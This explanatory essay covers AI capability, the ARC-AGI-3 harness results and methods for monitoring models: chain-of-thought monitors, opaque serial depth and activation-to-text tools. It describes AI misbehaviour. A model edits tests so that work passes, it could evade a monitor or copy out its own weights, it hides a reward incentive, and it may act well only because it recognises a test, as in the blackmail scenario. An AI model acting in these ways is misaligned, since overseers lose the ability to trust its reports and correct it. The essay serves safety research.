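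OpenAI states in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. This doesn't directly settle whether Penrose's argument is right. He can accept that a computer can prove a hard theorem, because it could in principle find any formal proof by trying all possible ones. But such results make it difficult to use his argument to predict which mathematical problems computers will fail to solve.

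### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies consciousness with a property of physical cause and effect, measured by Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is how much the present state of the whole system determines about its past and future, beyond what the parts determine when the system is divided at its weakest point.

Two lamps can be wired so that each switches to the other's last state. If the first is on and the second off, they swap at the next step. Cutting the influence in either direction makes part of the next state impossible to predict, so the pair has some integration. If the first lamp controls the second but the second doesn't affect the first, a cut from the second to the first changes nothing, so the pair's Φ, the measure of integration, is zero.

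Supporters of integrated information theory apply its measure to the physical machine, not to the program it runs. In a common chip, each part affects only a few others at a time. Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues analysed a simple computer that simulates a network of four units. The network would form an integrated whole if built directly in hardware, but by the theory's measure the computer breaks up into many small parts, whatever program it runs. The theory's supporters therefore expect that a digital computer could match human intelligence with almost no consciousness.

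Integrated information theory separates what a system can do from how conscious it is, which the theory measures as Φ. For example, a transformer that loops through four layers six times gives the same answers as one with 24 layers in a row that use copies of the same weights. A machine whose physical circuits formed a loop could have a higher Φ than one built as a one-way chain, even though no test of what they do would tell them apart. Running the looped model on an ordinary GPU wouldn't by itself create such circuits.

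Critics say this independence from behaviour makes the theory hard to test. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large, regular grid of very simple parts could have an enormous Φ while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which most critics found hard to believe. Koch, who argued in 1992 that the brain computes, later became a leading supporter of the theory and argued that consciousness can't be computed. Koch's two positions are compatible if intelligence and consciousness are separate.

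Of these four arguments, only Penrose's, if correct, would show that digital hardware itself prevents a system from performing some task. It depends on an unconfirmed claim about human insight.

### What predicts performance

Experiments that change one factor at a time are a better guide to what a system can do. Training, size and serial depth each affected scores on maths problems. Kapl and colleagues got higher scores by growing a network gradually and by using more different layers, and Huginn scored far higher when it ran its loop more times. Changing the type of GPU did not change the competition maths scores that Yuan and colleagues measured with precise arithmetic. Hardware still affects capability indirectly, because faster chips allow longer training, larger models and more steps before a deadline.

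Performance also depends on the software around a model, often called a harness. The harness passes information to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses, and determines how much of the earlier work the model can still use.

### Astra's two scores

In September 2026, one model got very different scores on the same test with two harnesses. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

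With the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's earlier reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and to condense long conversations. The two best scores came from different settings for reasoning effort, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
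|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the model did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. When it solved a game with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast. The improvement therefore seems more likely to come from the model reusing earlier results than from writing more, though the test doesn't separate the effect of preserving reasoning from that of condensing the conversation.

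OpenAI saw a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 38.3% with the two features switched on. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but OpenAI reports that Sol completed all six with the features on.

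These results make it hard to attribute a low score to a limit of the hardware, or even of the network. The 62.7% score fairly measured Astra under one set of conditions, but the same model could solve nearly everything under another. The choice of scores also affects comparisons between models. TNW acknowledges that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

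The right harness depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and argues that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as people do, should succeed with it. Responding to OpenAI's results in July, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted that general features open to all of a company's customers are also fair if testers report the settings and cost, according to The Decoder. The higher score is the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since customers can use those features.

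Astra also learned the games efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here. The result counts against the Dreyfuses' suggestion that a network might need a humanlike body to generalise sensibly, at least in games of this kind. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many everyday situations, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

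In a further test, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols. Such tools can also supply serial depth. For example, a model can write a short program that runs thousands of steps of Rule 110 instead of carrying out those steps itself. ARC Prize credits Astra's performance to the model and its tools together, because its human players had no such tools.

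Astra's notes also bear on the old debate about symbols. Astra invented a compact shorthand for the position of objects, the effects of controls and the order of planned moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees this as support for his long-standing view that AI needs symbolic models of the world, though he adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. The notes show that Astra can write symbols and use them in its plans, but not how the network produces them. The network could produce them by satisfying soft constraints in parallel, as Smolensky proposed.

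## At which level should one look to judge whether a system is safe?

A model can perform well on a task in a way that nobody wanted. Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program until it passes a set of tests, and the model changes the tests instead. The test results would look perfect. To find out what happened, an investigator could read the model's chain of thought, examine its activations, study its architecture (the network's design and how results pass from one step to the next) or check the records of the chips that ran it.

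No single level is enough. At present the chain of thought is the best place to look for a harmful plan, and the architecture helps people judge how much planning could happen outside it. Activations can contain information missing from the chain of thought, but the tools for reading them still make many mistakes. Hardware records can show how much a system computed and where, but they reveal little about the model's goals.

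### Reading the written reasoning

In the example, the model may well have written down what it was about to do. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that misbehaving models often write things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads this reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action or review it before it is carried out.

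A model may write out a plan merely from habit, or because it can't carry out the plan otherwise. Later training could change a habit, so the stronger argument for monitoring rests on necessity. It goes roughly like this:

1. The most serious harms, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company unnoticed, probably require long planning.
2. Long planning requires somewhere to keep intermediate results.
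3. In a transformer, activations pass only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token.
4. A chain of steps too long for the layers must therefore leave some of its intermediate results in the text.
5. The model learned from human writing, so by default it uses words in roughly their usual sense, and people can follow the text.

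Steps 3 and 4 follow from the transformer's design. Because of them, a model that can't track a ball through 1,024 swaps in one pass can do it by writing down each position, and a reader can then see where the ball went. The other steps depend on facts that could turn out differently.

Korbak and colleagues discuss several of these weak points themselves. They leave open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning, since a model that people trust with important systems might do damage in a few simple steps. Even if the argument holds, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and the missing part may be the part that matters. A model can also describe a different method from the one it used, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it had added two numbers.

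Step 5 depends on training. Reasoning models learn largely from rewards for correct answers, and with much more of this training their wording could drift away from ordinary language. Developers can also train on the chain of thought directly, for instance to keep it short or inoffensive, but this may make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out such training altogether, because it might also make models reason more safely.

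Some evidence suggests that the argument from necessity works in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that used tasks models did well on only with a chain of thought. The researchers looked for cases in which a model could succeed without a monitor noticing the behaviour in question, and the models struggled to do this. The result applies to the models of that time, and more capable ones might be better at avoiding detection.

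*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy way to track whether a model's chain of thought remains useful for monitoring. A language model rates the text's legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (roughly, whether it includes the reasoning one would expect). Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard such checks as a basic test that can't certify the text as understandable. A clear and complete solution to a maths problem would score well on both measures even if the model that wrote it had reached its answer in another way.

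### How long can the unwritten part be?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned step 4 into a number called the opaque serial depth, the length of the longest serial chain a model can run without passing through a step people can read. They calculate it by marking the points people can read and finding the longest chain of operations between them.

The small network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a serial depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If people can read only the input and the output, its opaque serial depth is also 9. If they could also read the activations of the second layer, the chain would split into stretches of six and three operations, and the opaque serial depth would be 6.

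For the largest Gemma 3 model, the upper bound on opaque serial depth is the 11,662 operations of a single forward pass. Writing more tokens lengthens the whole chain of operations, but each pass ends in a readable token, so the opaque serial depth stays within that bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would like AI systems to have a high serial depth and a low opaque serial depth, which means they welcome long reasoning if people can follow it.

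Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so merging kernels or moving the model to a slower chip doesn't change the depth. The size limit is needed because an enormous table of answers could replace almost any chain of steps, as with Rule 110. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so all published figures are upper bounds.

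Architecture makes a far larger difference than the exact count. The table treats the work of one layer as a single step and leaves out the smaller terms for long sums. It assumes 64 layers and, where length matters, a text of 1,000 tokens:

| Design | Longest chain without a readable step | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | one pass through the layers | 64 |
| Looped transformer, four rounds | four passes | 256 |
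| Recurrent network | once up through the layers and once along the text | 1,064 |
| Text diffusion, 48 rounds, if nobody can read the drafts | 48 passes | 3,072 |
| Latent reasoning at every token | a full pass for each token | 64,000 |

In the recurrent network in this table, a result can move up to the next layer or along to the next token, but it can't return to an earlier layer. The longest route therefore has 64 steps up and 1,000 along. Latent reasoning lets a result return to an earlier layer, so the route may run through all 64 layers again for every token.

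Some recurrent designs are less deep than this suggests. Mamba, for example, passes activations along the text, but its steps can combine in groups, like the swaps in the shell game, so it is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. At the other extreme, a model can store activations in a permanent memory and read them back later. Each stored item may build on earlier ones, so neither the number of layers nor the length of the text limits the model's depth.

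### Two counts that don't compare

A second version of the measure comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a clearer rule for what counts as readable. Under their rule, a model's output breaks the chain only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce this kind of output by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or computer code.
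- The output consists only of tokens whose meanings come from that training.
- Nobody has since altered the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

For an ordinary transformer, the depth is then approximately

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width (the number of activations at each position) and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms come from long sums, which a circuit can add up in pairs. With 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 64 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,504.

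That is less than half of 11,662, the figure for the largest Gemma 3 model at the same text length. But the two methods count different things as one operation, so we can't conclude from the lower figure that the first model can do less unwritten reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count an addition, a multiplication or a function of one number as one operation, while Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one. Suppose a unit multiplies two activations by fixed weights, adds the products and turns a negative total into zero. This is a chain of three operations by Brown-Cohen's method and one by Sheffield's.

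The small network is an extreme case. It has only one input and its weights are fixed, so its output is a function of a single number, and the second method gives it a depth of 1 instead of 9. The gap is smaller for a real model, but still large. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, at its maximum text length of 32,768 tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 by hand, and Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954. Part of this difference arises because the second method also packs two 16-bit activations into one 32-bit number.

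Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they were calculated by the same rules and with similar effort. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's design secret report the model's depth as a multiple of a public model's. Jakub Pachocki made this kind of comparison when he said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design either.

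The measure can reveal large changes when the same method is used throughout. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token, so a model with 16 times as many would be about twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth would double every three to four years if training computation kept growing at its recent rate. None of the open models that write a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. By contrast, feeding activations back for 1,000 steps would immediately multiply a model's depth by 1,000.

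A company can do the calculation before training begins, because it needs only the design, the training plan and how the company intends to run the model. This is useful for deciding what to build, but the figure can't reflect what training does to the model's chain of thought. If the chain of thought turned into gibberish during ordinary training, the model's depth by this measure wouldn't change.

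### Is depth a good proxy?

By Sheffield and colleagues' definition, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, has a much higher depth for its number of layers than most transformers. This is mainly because of a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small grid of numbers. Each run adds 100 operations to the depth, and the procedure runs twice in each of 61 layers, for a total of 12,200. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't carry out a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a flaw in their definition that these operations count toward depth.

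They suggest a better measure might give less weight to chains with very little computation. Kimi-K3, another deep open model, is a harder case because its extra depth comes from a recurrent form of attention that does use learned weights. They find this extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if it came from additional layers.

A more serious objection came from tests that independent researchers published in September 2026. In one, OpenAI models had to follow long calculations without writing any steps. At a 50% success rate, Astra could follow calculations about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as long as GPT-4. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, depth alone doesn't explain the sevenfold difference between them.

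Astra may have found shortcuts through some of these calculations. On new versions of the test that made shortcuts harder, all the models did worse, but Astra still led by about a factor of three. In another test, with questions that link several facts, Astra could often follow four or five links and Sol only two or three. A third group estimated how long people need for the tasks that a model solves half the time without writing anything. The estimate for Astra was between eight minutes and an hour, while earlier models had reached two or three minutes.

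These were quick tests of artificial tasks, and the researchers stressed that the time estimate was rough, but the results all point in the same direction. One explanation is that Astra makes better use of a similar depth, as the grown network did in the experiments by Kapl and colleagues. Another is that Astra may be a looped model, which can look up a memorised fact in one round and use it to look up another in the next.

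It's also unclear what Pachocki's figure includes. Sheffield and colleagues mention a variant of the looped transformer in which different rounds share a key-value cache. The early rounds for one token can then use results from late rounds for the previous token, so the unread chain grows with the length of the text even if there are few rounds per token. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra shares a cache in this way. If it does, a figure for a single token would leave out this growth, which a correct calculation of opaque serial depth would include.

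OpenAI reported lower monitorability for Astra than for its previous models, and Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible but unproven cause. They recommend using depth alongside direct tests of monitorability and of what models can do without writing. Depth can still help detect a radical change in design, but it's a poor guide to small differences between models.

### DiffusionGemma and the meaning of "readable"

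Both versions of the measure depend on a judgement about what people can read. Between rounds, DiffusionGemma passes on both a readable draft and mixtures of likely tokens, which are lists of numbers. Engels and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 608,016 operations over 48 rounds if people can't read what the model passes on, and 23,571 if they can. The corresponding figure for Gemma 4, which writes one token at a time, is 21,235.

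Engels and colleagues argue for the lower number. When they restricted the mixtures to tokens with a probability of at least 3%, the model did as well as before. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled nearby words in the final text. Many of the eight most likely tokens at each position had no clear connection with that text. These may be noise, though the researchers can't rule out that some of them carry information.

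Sheffield and colleagues count the same model as having high depth. Their rule excludes mixtures of tokens because nothing in ordinary text corresponds to them, no matter how well researchers can currently interpret them. They also expect such interpretation to work less well as models get larger. The disagreement is about whether to trust a successful translation of one model's activations or to rely only on text that needs no translation.

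Engels and colleagues also compared how much a monitor could infer from the finished text of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. In some tests, they changed the prompt in ways that affected the model's answer, and the monitor had to detect the effect. In others, every correct solution needed one of a few known methods, such as a particular theorem, and the monitor had to find evidence of that method. The two models were similarly monitorable.

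Part of the reason may be that DiffusionGemma wrote long answers passage by passage, so readable text separated one passage from the next. Shorter chains of thought are normally harder to monitor, and DiffusionGemma's were shorter than Gemma 4's, so the comparison may slightly understate how readable its reasoning is. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public set of tasks meant to reveal misbehaviour, so the tests couldn't show whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour if it occurred.

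A reader may understand each draft without knowing how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues distinguish understanding a snapshot of a computation from understanding the process that connects the snapshots. In an ordinary chain of thought, the order of the text gives at least a first idea of the process. DiffusionGemma can change any word in any round, and in the "Gold" example only the intermediate drafts contained the digit that later numbers depended on. An investigator would need to keep the drafts and work out which words influenced which others.

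### Turning activations into sentences

Some safety measurements cover only what a model writes. In its system card for Astra, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI explains that it measures "metagaming" this way. Metagaming is a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The measurement would not include such reasoning if it occurred only in the model's activations.

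Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode. The tool of that name translates a list of activations into a short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers record the activations at one position in a text, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
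2. A second model, which starts as a copy of the first, receives these numbers in place of a word and writes a description.
3. A third model, a copy of the first one's layers up to that point, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the reproduced numbers as close to the originals as possible.

The idea is that a description must contain the important information if another model can reconstruct the activations from it. The researchers measure success as

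1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activations).

A reconstructor that always gave the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The copies scored 0.3 to 0.4 after first learning from summaries of ordinary texts, and 0.6 to 0.8 after further training.

The training doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers rephrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

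In one safety test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to use a calculation tool for a sum with the answer 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, which could look like deception to someone who read only the text. According to the descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool and later used that result. Words about deception appeared only when it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict but hadn't planned to mislead anyone. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this account.

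Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions of a model's activations to test whether the descriptions captured something the model used. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty", converted the new description back into activations and used these to adjust the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. Their edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, which makes it more likely that they had changed the model's information about the reward and not just its choice of word.

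The tool can also help find the cause of a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began, as if the user's first language were the important fact. The researchers therefore checked the training data and found foreign-language questions that had been translated into English, with the answers left in the original language.

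A more worrying possibility is that a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. In one test, a model learns that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 didn't, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario. Such references were more common in tests than in real conversations, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Nobody can check directly what the model recognised, but we would expect this pattern if the descriptions were at least partly right.

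The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more often true. But the researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the input text. Claims about a model's aims can't be checked against that text, so investigators need other evidence, such as the effect of changing the activations.

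Even an accurate description covers only one layer at one position. To read every step of a long task this way, another large model would have to describe each of thousands of positions, and someone would still have to connect the descriptions. The tool therefore seems best suited to suggesting explanations that other methods can test. In a trial with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, automated investigators found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively with the tool than without it. Sheffield and colleagues still think methods of this kind aren't yet reliable enough to replace a readable chain of thought.

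### What the hardware can add

Records from the chips are the least direct evidence of a model's aims. A 200-token answer from Llama 3 8B takes about 3.2 trillion operations, whether it contains a recipe or a plan to change a company's tests. A developer could train one copy of the model to follow safety rules and another to ignore them. The copies would have different weights but the same layers. If they processed texts of the same length on the same system, they would run the same kernels in the same order, and an investigator couldn't tell from a log of those kernels which copy was safer.

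Such records are more useful for questions about scale. A thousand Rubin GPUs can perform at most about 3.5 × 10²³ operations on 16-bit numbers in a day. If an investigator knows that a company had only these chips for a month, they can calculate the most computation it could have used to train a model in that time. The same total could also come from many small training runs or from answering users' questions.

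Scale matters for safety when many models work together. Suppose 1,000 agents run for an hour and exchange activations instead of text. Their longest unread chain may be hardly longer than that of a single agent reasoning in activations for an hour, but the group does about 1,000 times as much unread computation. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that depth, the length of the longest unread chain, doesn't capture this difference. They propose also tracking the total number of operations in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

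An investigator could count operations from hardware records, but could not tell from them whether the agents exchanged text. The volume of data might be a clue, since a token from a vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits, while 8,192 activations at 16 bits each take up 131,072 bits, about 7,000 times as much. But chips that share a single large model also exchange activations constantly, so heavy traffic between chips could come from one ordinary model that writes out its reasoning. To tell the two cases apart, the investigator would have to know which software was running and how it connected the models.
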